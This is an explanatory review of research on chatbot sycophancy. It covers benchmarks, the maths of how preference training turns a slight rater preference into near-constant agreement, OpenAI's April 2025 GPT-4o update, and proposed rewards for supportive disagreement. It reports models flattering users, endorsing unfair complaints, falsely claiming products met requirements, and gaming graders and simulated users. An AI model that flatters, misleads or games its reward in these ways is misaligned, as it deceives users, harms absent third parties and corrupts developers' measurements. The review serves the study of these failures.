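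In 20 of the conversations, the researchers had rewritten the distressed person's messages to sound angry or resistant to help. The leading models did only as well as the average human supporter in these conversations, though they had done better in the ordinary ones. People were more likely to point out the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat reassurance. Twenty conversations are too few to be sure, but this is a plausible weakness in models that have learned to be consistently pleasant.

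*HEART* also used language models as judges. They agreed with human raters 78.7% of the time, almost as often as the humans agreed with each other. When the models and humans disagreed, the models more often favoured warm but generic messages. The team includes staff of Hippocratic AI, whose model came second in the resulting ranking.

The HEART researchers acknowledge that they measured how empathetic a message sounds to a reader, not how supported anyone felt. They also didn't explicitly score the ability to set boundaries while staying engaged. The supporters' replies were only one to three sentences long, which leaves little room to show understanding, disagree and explain why.

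### How the replies about the birthday dinner would score

None of these tests directly measures supportive disagreement. The table shows how three of the replies to the user who skipped her sister's birthday dinner would probably do on each test, judging by what the test measures. Nobody has run the tests on these replies.

| Test | Flattering reply | Blunt reply | Supportive disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
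| ELEPHANT: validation | Fails | Passes | Probably fails |
| ELEPHANT: framing | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| ELEPHANT: both sides of the dispute | Fails if the sister also hears that she is right | Passes | Passes |
| Social Sycophancy Scale | Very sycophantic | Not sycophantic | Slightly sycophantic at most |
| Yu and Rau's sycophancy scale | Very sycophantic | Not sycophantic | Slightly sycophantic at most |
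| HEART | Probably does well | Does badly | Uncertain |

ELEPHANT's validation measure would probably penalize the supportive reply for saying "wanting a night in makes sense." The 2025 version might not have, because in it Cheng and colleagues defined the fault as empathy without critique. That version also treated any acknowledgement of wrongdoing as a refusal to endorse, so a reply could have passed with one mild criticism in a paragraph of praise.

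The supportive reply shouldn't score as flattery on either rating scale, since it questions the user's assumption and doesn't tell her what she wants to hear. But the blunt reply would score at least as well. The Social Sycophancy Scale even counts enthusiasm as a sign of sycophancy, although readers like enthusiasm and a reply can be enthusiastic without endorsing anything.

HEART would penalise the blunt reply for lacking empathy and would probably credit the supportive one for responding to the details and offering a next step. However, its guidelines tell judges to look for replies that avoid judgement, and "I don't think she's being dramatic" is a judgement. The flattering reply could do well because HEART doesn't assess whether the user deserves the support she gets.

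A developer could therefore end up with a blunt model by using only the sycophancy tests, or a flattering one by using only HEART. Scoring the same replies for both care and honesty would help, as Pulipaka and colleagues do with their two scales. The test would also need cases in which the user is right, such as the version of the dinner story in which she was recovering from surgery, so that a model couldn't pass by gently finding fault with everyone.

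## Why does training on user preferences favour agreement?

Training can make a chatbot flatter users more, even if its developer tests for flattery. Chatbots usually go through preference training, in which developers adjust the model using people's choices between replies. If people choose the agreeing reply only slightly more often, the trained model may agree almost every time. But people don't always choose the agreeing reply, and some models agree too readily even before preference training.

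### How preference training works

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which starts with a model that has already learned to imitate example replies.

1. Collect comparisons. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a rater picks the better one. These choices are the preference data.
2. Fit a reward model. A second model learns to score replies, so that the ones raters preferred tend to score higher.
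3. Optimise the chatbot. The developer adjusts the chatbot to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

The penalty is there because the reward model's scores are reliable only for replies similar to those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the chatbot might also keep repeating a few high-scoring replies.

The second step often relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns scores into probabilities:

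P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being preferred. As the gap grows, the higher-scoring reply's chance approaches 100%.

For the third step, there is an exact formula for where ideal training would end:

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The starting model produces reply y with probability π0(y), and the trained model produces it with probability π*(y). The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is small, the chatbot can move far from the starting model to get higher scores. Rafailov and colleagues' own method trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but aims for the same result.

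### How a 60% preference becomes 98% agreement

Suppose raters compare two replies to the user who skipped her sister's birthday dinner, and 60% prefer the flattering one to the supportive disagreement. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the flattering reply scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model was equally likely to write either reply and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58. The trained model then flatters her about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the disagreement.

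This happens because the training rewards high scores rather than reproducing the raters' split. The table shows how often the trained model would agree for other values, again starting from equal odds.

| Raters who prefer the agreeing reply | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 27% | 12% |
| 52% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

The calculation assumes that the model has only two replies to choose from, that the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, that the reward model captures those choices perfectly, and that training reaches the ideal end point. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. The result also depends heavily on the starting odds. A model that at first flattered this user once in a thousand replies would end up doing so only about 5% of the time.

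Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most common form of preference training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that it increases agreement with a user's false belief if agreeing replies tend to score higher than correcting ones, and reduces that agreement if they tend to score lower. Agreeing replies don't always score higher when a majority of raters prefer them, because a few comparisons in which nearly everyone rejects the agreeing reply can outweigh many in which it narrowly wins.

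They then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, replies that accepted the wrong answer scored higher on average than replies that corrected it. They tested the effect of optimisation with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N increased, the chosen replies became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. So preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy, and for most of these questions it would have reduced it.

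### Do raters simply like flattery?

Preference data shows mixed support for flattery, even though users often pick a sycophantic chatbot when they can compare it with others.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply the crowdworkers chose, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies, and this preference conflicted with the preference for agreement when the user was wrong.

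The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, using 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the agreeing reply, though on the hardest misconceptions they scored below it 45% of the time. The agreeing replies were hard to beat because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts. The better scores for corrections with explanations are encouraging for supportive disagreement, which includes giving a reason.

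Some of the apparent preference for flattery may be a preference for kindness. For the 2025 version of ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, made the most detailed check. They had a language model judge both how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. (They call agreeing replies "validating", though they mostly mean endorsement.) They examined three datasets:

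- HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose replies as if they had written the requests themselves
- Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on replies to their own messages
- Community Alignment, which researchers designed to capture diverse values, with raters from five countries.

Each margin in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

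| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
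| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. The 60% in the worked example is therefore realistic for two of the three datasets. But the more agreeable replies may also have been longer or better written, so the figures don't show how much agreement itself contributed.

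Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is appropriate. The results for valid factual claims support this, and raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to several kinds of doubtful claim. The Chatbot Arena results are much less reassuring for companion models, because the table's largest margin in favour of agreement is for users' invalid claims about morality and relationships, a category that would include an unfair complaint about a sister.

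One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena voters rate replies to messages they wrote themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings will produce more sycophancy, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. The comparison is consistent with this but can't confirm it, since the datasets also differ in their instructions, users and replies.

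If most users in a dataset are right, raters have good reason to favour replies that agree with them. A reward model might learn from this to score agreement highly in general, even when the user is wrong.

### When the judge is another model

Developers also use language models as judges, because they cost less than human raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o wrote a plainer and a more sycophantic answer to each. People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, while three AI judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, chose it about 75–85% of the time. A company that replaced its raters with these judges could have introduced a preference for flattery that the raters didn't have.

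The instructions given to a judge can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness equated support with endorsement, rewarding replies that "validate their views" and marking down those that "challenge the user's position".

The researchers then trained a small model on scores from judges with instructions like these, covering 20 qualities. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite qualities. The difference is modest, and they had picked the 20 qualities because these seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 random qualities, inappropriate agreement was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. But supportiveness, which a companion's developer would surely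 ask for, produced the largest difference, six percentage points.

### Agreement before preference training

Preference training may also contribute less to sycophancy than people assume. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, using copies the developers had released from each stage of training. By the end of instruction tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example replies, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Tülu 3 averaged 47.5% on ELEPHANT's measures before instruction tuning, 74.5% after it, and 73.7% after preference training.

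These results are consistent with the formula for ideal training, in which the starting model matters as much as the scores. If raters have no preference between agreement and disagreement, a model that already agrees too much will keep doing so.

Instruction tuning may itself have passed on raters' preferences to the three models, because larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the instruction data. All three are also small, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and leading models may behave differently. On ELEPHANT, the jump during instruction tuning was mainly in validation and indirectness, so part of it may reflect models learning to be considerate. The study is good evidence that fixing the preference data alone won't remove sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause.

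### What Claude users rated highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, looked at ratings from people using a chatbot in their own lives. It concerns disempowerment, which means that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values. In some conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said the user should leave. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages in full and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

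The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations without reading them individually. The most common severe problem was a severe potential for false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

They then examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But the share was well below average when there were signs that users had actually adopted Claude's value judgements or acted on its advice in ways that didn't fit their own values. Some people had sent messages that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users who seemed to have adopted false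 beliefs still gave above-average ratings, probably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

The ratings are low partly because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Still, the results suggest that people can be pleased with advice when they get it but unhappy after they follow it.

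To find out whether a reward model would favour the same conversations, the researchers created 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then used best-of-N sampling to select the replies that scored highest on a standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. This did not change the rate of disempowerment much. The reward model therefore lacked the clear bias in users' ratings, but it also did little to discourage disempowering replies.

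This is weaker evidence about flattery than it might seem. When a user asked for a moral verdict, the researchers counted a direct answer as disempowering, but not a reply that sent the user back to their own values. A direct answer to "was I wrong?" could therefore count against a model whether it flattered the user or disagreed with them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave users' ratings a larger role in training an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT for about 500 million people a week. The company reported that the update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's hidden instructions to limit it. The next day, it began restoring the previous version.

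OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including ones to memory and to the use of more recent data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift.

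An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an agreeing reply 0.2 lower than a disagreeing one, while users' ratings score it 0.4 higher. If the ratings have a quarter of the weight, the agreeing reply scores 0.05 lower overall. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained model then agrees about 38% of the time. If the ratings have half the weight and everyone's preferences stay the same, the agreeing reply scores 0.1 higher, and the model agrees about 73% of the time.

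OpenAI didn't publish its real weights or report what happened when it removed each change separately, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The episode is good evidence that users' ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it can't show how much they contributed here.

OpenAI also explained why it had missed the problem. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI trusted them over the testers. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, choices between replies and how much people used the model. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings is likely to do well on such a trial, whether or not it gives good advice.

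### What a rating leaves out

The user who skipped the dinner can rate the AI's reply, but her sister can't. If the reply calls the sister dramatic, the user may give it a thumbs-up, which will count as a success in the training data. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with a friend, who might consider how the advice could affect everyone involved and relationships in their community. A friend who knows both sisters may have to face the other one next week. Independent raters don't fully solve the problem, because they too read only the user's version of events.

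The rating also comes too early. People who choose quickly tend to favour praise, and the user gives her thumbs-up or thumbs-down before she has rung her sister or decided not to. If the filmed couples had learned how to talk from same-day ratings, they would have learned to joke about their problems, although being direct predicted more change.

Asking users again a week later would catch some of these cases, such as the people who regretted sending messages Claude had written, but not all of them. A user who still believes her sister was being dramatic may be just as happy with the flattering reply, especially if the two haven't spoken since.

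## Which training signals would reward supportive disagreement?

To train a chatbot that disagrees kindly, a developer needs a score that ranks supportive disagreement above flattery. Users' immediate ratings often don't provide one. Researchers and companies have tried or suggested six alternatives, some of which have been tested more than others.

| Signal | What earns the reward | Who gives the score | How far testing has gone |
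|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles | Following a written standard of conduct | Another AI model | Companies have trained models this way |
| Separate scores | Both understanding and honesty | Users, raters or AI models | Researchers have trained models on several kinds of empathy score, but without honesty |
| The other side's story | Giving compatible verdicts to both parties | An AI model that compares the verdicts | A test, not yet a reward |
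| Later ratings | Satisfaction once the outcome is known | A simulated user | Trained on shopping, restaurant and course advice |
| Simulated users | Improving the simulated user's mood | An AI model playing the user | Trained on emotional support |
| Asking before judging | Treating the user's claim as an open question | No scorer yet | An instruction, not yet a reward |

### Grading replies against written principles

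A company can write down how its chatbot should behave and have another AI model grade replies against that text. Anthropic calls its text for Claude a constitution. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how the company used it to reduce sycophancy in personal advice.

The researchers sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out 37,657 in which someone asked what they should do in their own life, such as whether to take a job. About three-quarters of these were about health, careers, relationships or money.

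A second classifier tested for sycophancy by checking whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

| Conversations | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| User pushed back against Claude | 18% |
| User did not push back | 9% |

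Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also helped some users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

Anthropic thinks pushback is part of the reason sycophancy is more common in relationship conversations. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. But this difference can't explain much by itself. If pushback adds nine points to the rate of sycophancy, six more conversations with pushback in every hundred would add only about half a point, far less than the 16 points by which the relationship rate exceeded the overall rate. One-sided stories, which Anthropic also mentions, probably matter more.

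The researchers identified the ways users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. They used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships. Claude produced two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed the constitution.

The researchers tested the resulting models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, choosing ones in which earlier models had been sycophantic. They gave each new model the first part of the conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself, which makes it harder to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it also improved in other areas. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its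 answer when the user objected, while Opus 4.7 explained that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic warns that many things change between one model and the next, so it can't say how much the new training data contributed. Measuring that would require a second version of Opus 4.7 trained without the data. Claude models did the grading in both training and the analysis, so a blind spot they share could go undetected in both. The researchers checked only a small subset of the results by hand. The classifier measured sycophancy, not felt understanding, so a cold model could have scored just as well.

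OpenAI used a similar signal to train GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored replies for sycophancy on conversations that resembled real ChatGPT traffic, then used the scores as a reward. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Results from real traffic are more convincing than results on prepared messages, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole drop.

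A model can also learn to flatter in ways that its grader overlooks. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, it can leave out an unwelcome consideration, use "balanced" wording that leads users to the conclusion they wanted, or defer to users when it should question their judgement. The reply "Only you can know whether she's being dramatic" contains no praise or agreement, but it leaves the user's opinion of her sister unchallenged.

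The principles themselves can be flawed. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, argues that labels rewarding affirmation teach models to confuse empathic support with endorsement. A written standard would therefore have to give credit for acknowledging the user's exhaustion but not for condemning her sister on the user's word alone.

### Scoring understanding and honesty separately

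A single grade doesn't show whether a reply lost marks for coldness or for flattery. Separate scores for felt understanding and honesty do, but the developer then has to combine them. The table gives invented scores for the four replies to the user who missed her sister's birthday dinner. The weighted sum is 0.7 times felt understanding plus 0.3 times honesty.

| Reply | Felt understanding | Honesty | Weighted sum | Product |
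|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Blunt | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Vaguely hedging | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Supportively disagreeing | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| The same reply, if raters feel less understood because it disagrees | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

With the original scores, supportive disagreement beats flattery by 0.83 to 0.66. But people tend to think that someone who disagrees with them has listened less well. If that lowers the understanding score to 0.5, flattery wins by 0.66 to 0.62. Multiplying the two scores puts supportive disagreement ahead again, because a high score for understanding can't make up for an honesty score close to zero.

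Suppose the model chooses only between the flattering and supportive replies, starts with equal odds and has a penalty strength β of 0.1. Under the formula for ideal preference training, the original weighted sums lead it to disagree supportively about 85% of the time. After raters lower the understanding score, it flatters about 60% of the time. If the developer multiplies the lowered scores instead of adding them, it disagrees supportively about 97% of the time.

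Changing the weights could also fix the problem. In this example, supportive disagreement still ranks first with the lowered score as long as understanding has less than two-thirds of the weight. But to choose a safe weight, the developer would have to know how heavily raters penalise disagreement. Multiplying the scores leaves more room for error, since the supportive reply stays ahead of the other three until its understanding score falls to about 0.22.

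Multiplying the scores also increases the effect of mistakes in the honesty score. If the user had been recovering from surgery and had warned her sister a week ahead, "You did nothing wrong" might deserve 0.9 for honesty. A judge that treated all agreement as dishonest would give it 0.1, and a good reply would get a low overall score.

*PERM* (2026) already combines separate scores in a similar way. It trains a model on the harmonic mean of three scores, one of which estimates whether the person seeking support would feel understood. For two scores u and h, the harmonic mean is 2uh/(u + h). As with multiplication, one low score sharply lowers the result. This formula would give the marked-down supportive reply 0.64 and the flattering one 0.18. However, all three of PERM's scores measure empathy.

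*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds up weighted scores for empathy, information quality, naturalness and strategy, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a companion model with one reward model for empathy and another for sounding human. Neither system scores honesty separately. Combining scores has therefore been tested, but using it to reward understanding and honesty together is still a proposal.

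It also matters who scores the understanding. In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) trained reward models partly on empathy ratings from people who had taken part in the conversations. Across 672 conversations, perceived empathy and satisfaction correlated at 0.64. Empathy may have satisfied people, or people who liked the result may have rated everything highly. In the second case, a user pleased to be told she was right would also report feeling understood, and the understanding score would partly measure agreement. An independent judge could avoid some of this by checking only whether the reply represents her message accurately, though that would measure enacted responsiveness and not whether she felt understood.

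A model could still exploit two scores, one for understanding and one for honesty. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that when their humanlikeness reward model learned from isolated remarks, it favoured ones that sounded natural but didn't fit the conversation. Similarly, a companion could learn to open every reply with "I can hear how exhausted you are" to raise its understanding score, then add one mild criticism to raise its honesty score.

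### Telling the story from the other side

Giving a model both sides of a dispute tests whether it favours whoever is typing. The results vary with how a developer instructs the model. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) ran this test on chatbots with different personas, using 1,591 pairs of stories. The most sycophantic persona cleared both sides in 63% of disputes, compared with 19% for an objective one.

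The rewritten stories in those pairs often leave out important details. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a cleaner design with 60 disputes. For each dispute, the researchers drew up a set of facts and wrote an account from each party's point of view. Every prompt contained both accounts, and prompts about the same dispute differed only in which account was the user's and which came first.

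In one dispute, roommates disagreed about whether to wash the dinner dishes immediately or leave them to soak overnight. If the model favours immediate washing more strongly when that is the user's opinion, it is favouring the user. Missing details can't explain the difference, because the rest of the text is identical. But real users seldom include a fair account of the other person's position, so this design leaves out much of what makes relationship advice difficult.

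Both papers use the comparison to measure models. To make it a training signal, a developer could generate replies to both versions of a dispute and reward the pair only if the verdicts are compatible. For example, telling the user that her sister had reason to be hurt is compatible with telling the sister the same thing.

A model could most easily earn this reward by telling everyone "You both have a point." It could also stay consistent by always siding with the older sibling. The scorer would also have to compare what the verdicts imply about each person, because "You did nothing wrong" clears a different person depending on who receives it. As the title of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) indicates, training for consistency can strengthen faults that a model already has. So a developer would need to include some disputes for which people have agreed on a fair verdict.

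### Rating advice after its consequences

When people rate advice immediately, they have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters a simulated outcome first. In simplified notation, they compare two quantities:

- Foresight value = E_b[U]
- Hindsight value = E_w[U]

U is how well things turn out for the user, and E is the expected value. b is what the user believes after the conversation, and w is a model of the world that the conversation hasn't influenced. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value. The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate. Their errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so it gains nothing by misleading them.

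In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, a shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see which of three products met it, but the shopper couldn't. A larger language model played the shopper, decided whether to buy, and compared the service from different conversations, either immediately or after learning more about the outcome. The researchers then trained chatbots on each kind of comparison.

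When chatbots were trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their advice fell. One chatbot trained this way falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution. The researchers also had 200 people use either a chatbot trained on immediate feedback or one trained with hindsight.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
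| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at the end of the chat, so immediate ratings could not have shown which one was misleading them. This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating matters when advice has a checkable result, but much weaker evidence about flattery. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate feedback 0.700 and the model trained with hindsight 0.667.

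Whether a user was wise to ring a hurt sister is harder to judge than whether a television has 8K resolution, because it depends on what the user said, how the sister took it and what the user hoped for. A simulator would have to invent the sister's character and reactions from one irritated message. If the simulated sisters always forgave people who apologised, the chatbot would learn to recommend apologies regardless of who was at fault.

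Following up with real people would avoid the need to invent an outcome. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after Claude has given them guidance, but as research rather than as a source of rewards. Zou and colleagues' system covers a much shorter period, simulating up to three further turns of a conversation and giving earlier replies credit for what follows. This could reward a remark that stings at first but leads to a better conversation, though it couldn't show what happened later in people's lives, such as whether two sisters made up.

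### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Simulated users can also react during the conversation. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to play users, each with a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each of the chatbot's replies, this model estimates how the user would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The chatbot's reward is the final score divided by 100.

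The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 supportive scenarios. Its score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, about level with GPT-4o's 79.9. But the test and the training use the same kind of simulated user, played by default by the same language model, so the trained model may have partly learned what scores well with that simulator. Its instructions also gave it the goal of improving a friend's mood or making their relationship closer, neither of which requires honesty.

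*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a serious problem with this reward. In RLVER's standard set, 24.6% of the simulated users have a hidden wish to be cleared of blame. The researchers retrained the same small model with different shares of these users, from none to half. They tested each version on 1,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, where the forum had faulted the writer in half of the posts. They counted a reply as an endorsement if it told the writer they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

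The original model endorsed 34% of the writers whom the forum had faulted. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users raised that rate by 3 to 4 points. The model became more likely to endorse writers in general, but no worse at distinguishing who was at fault.

The researchers separated these two possibilities with signal-detection theory:

- Discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
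- Threshold: c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

H is the rate at which the model endorses writers the forum cleared, F is the rate for writers the forum faulted, and z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. When the share of validation-seekers rose from zero to half, the threshold fell by 0.46 and discrimination rose slightly, by 0.12.

The lower threshold also affected people who wanted the truth. Endorsement of at-fault writers rose by 11 points when they asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request. During training, the model had no access to the simulated users' goals, so it learned a policy that worked reasonably well on average. When the researchers revealed those goals, the model learned to endorse at least 96% of the people who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault.

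Replacing the emotion score with an AI judge's general rating of the conversation didn't solve the problem. The judge didn't see the user's goal or emotion score, but it could see how the user had reacted. Several standard tests of sycophancy and empathy also failed to detect the change. The experiment used a small model and one family of simulators, so the exact numbers may not apply to leading chatbots.

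Without any validation-seeking users, the model stayed close to its original rate. Removing them prevented extra flattery but did not teach the model to disagree. A developer could try adding simulated users whose mood improves after an accurate, considerate correction, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Their measure of endorsement could help, since it rarely counted a warm reply as an endorsement if the reply also named the writer's fault.

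Other researchers have made simulated users harder to win over. *EIBench* (2026) gives them separate scores for anger and trust and instructs them not to accept apologies or solutions too quickly. A token gesture changes a score by only one or two points, while a reply that deals with the user's concern can change it by more. This should discourage empty sympathy. But if the user's concern is that her sister is dramatic, a detailed argument that she is right might still reduce her anger most.

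Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, change what the chatbot is rewarded for as the conversation develops. At each turn, a model writes a new marking scheme and gives different weights to three kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means understanding the user's perspective and helping to clarify or reframe it. Affective empathy means recognising and validating feelings, and proactive empathy means helping the person move forward. Someone in distress might need mainly affective empathy at first and proactive empathy later.

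With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, this training method raised the score on the kind of test RLVER uses from 46.5 to 91.4. On another empathy test, the same trained model scored 83.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge but only 38.4 with GPT-5.5. It beat the earlier methods with both judges, but the size of the gain depends on the judge.

Changing priorities during a conversation could suit supportive disagreement, because a chatbot could attend to the user's exhaustion before questioning her account of the dinner. None of the three scores measures honesty, though reframing might include mentioning the sister's hurt. A developer could add honesty as a fourth score, but its weight should stay above zero while the user is upset. Otherwise, the chatbot could earn the highest score by flattering her first and correcting her later, and she may leave before the correction.

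### Asking before judging

People often present their opinions to a chatbot as settled facts. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, tested whether the wording affects sycophancy. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then turned each into statements of varying certainty. For example, they reworded "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" as claims beginning "I believe" or "I am convinced".

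Two AI judges scored replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for five kinds of sycophancy, up to a total of 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while those to statements scored about 24 percentage points higher on the scale. Sycophancy also increased as users sounded more certain.

The researchers then told the models to rewrite the user's statement as a neutral question and answer that question themselves. The table shows statistical estimates of sycophancy, not points on the 15-point scale. Lower numbers mean less sycophancy.

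| Method | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.13 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Same model rewrites the statement, then answers | 0.16 |
| One model rewrites it and another answers | −0.55 |

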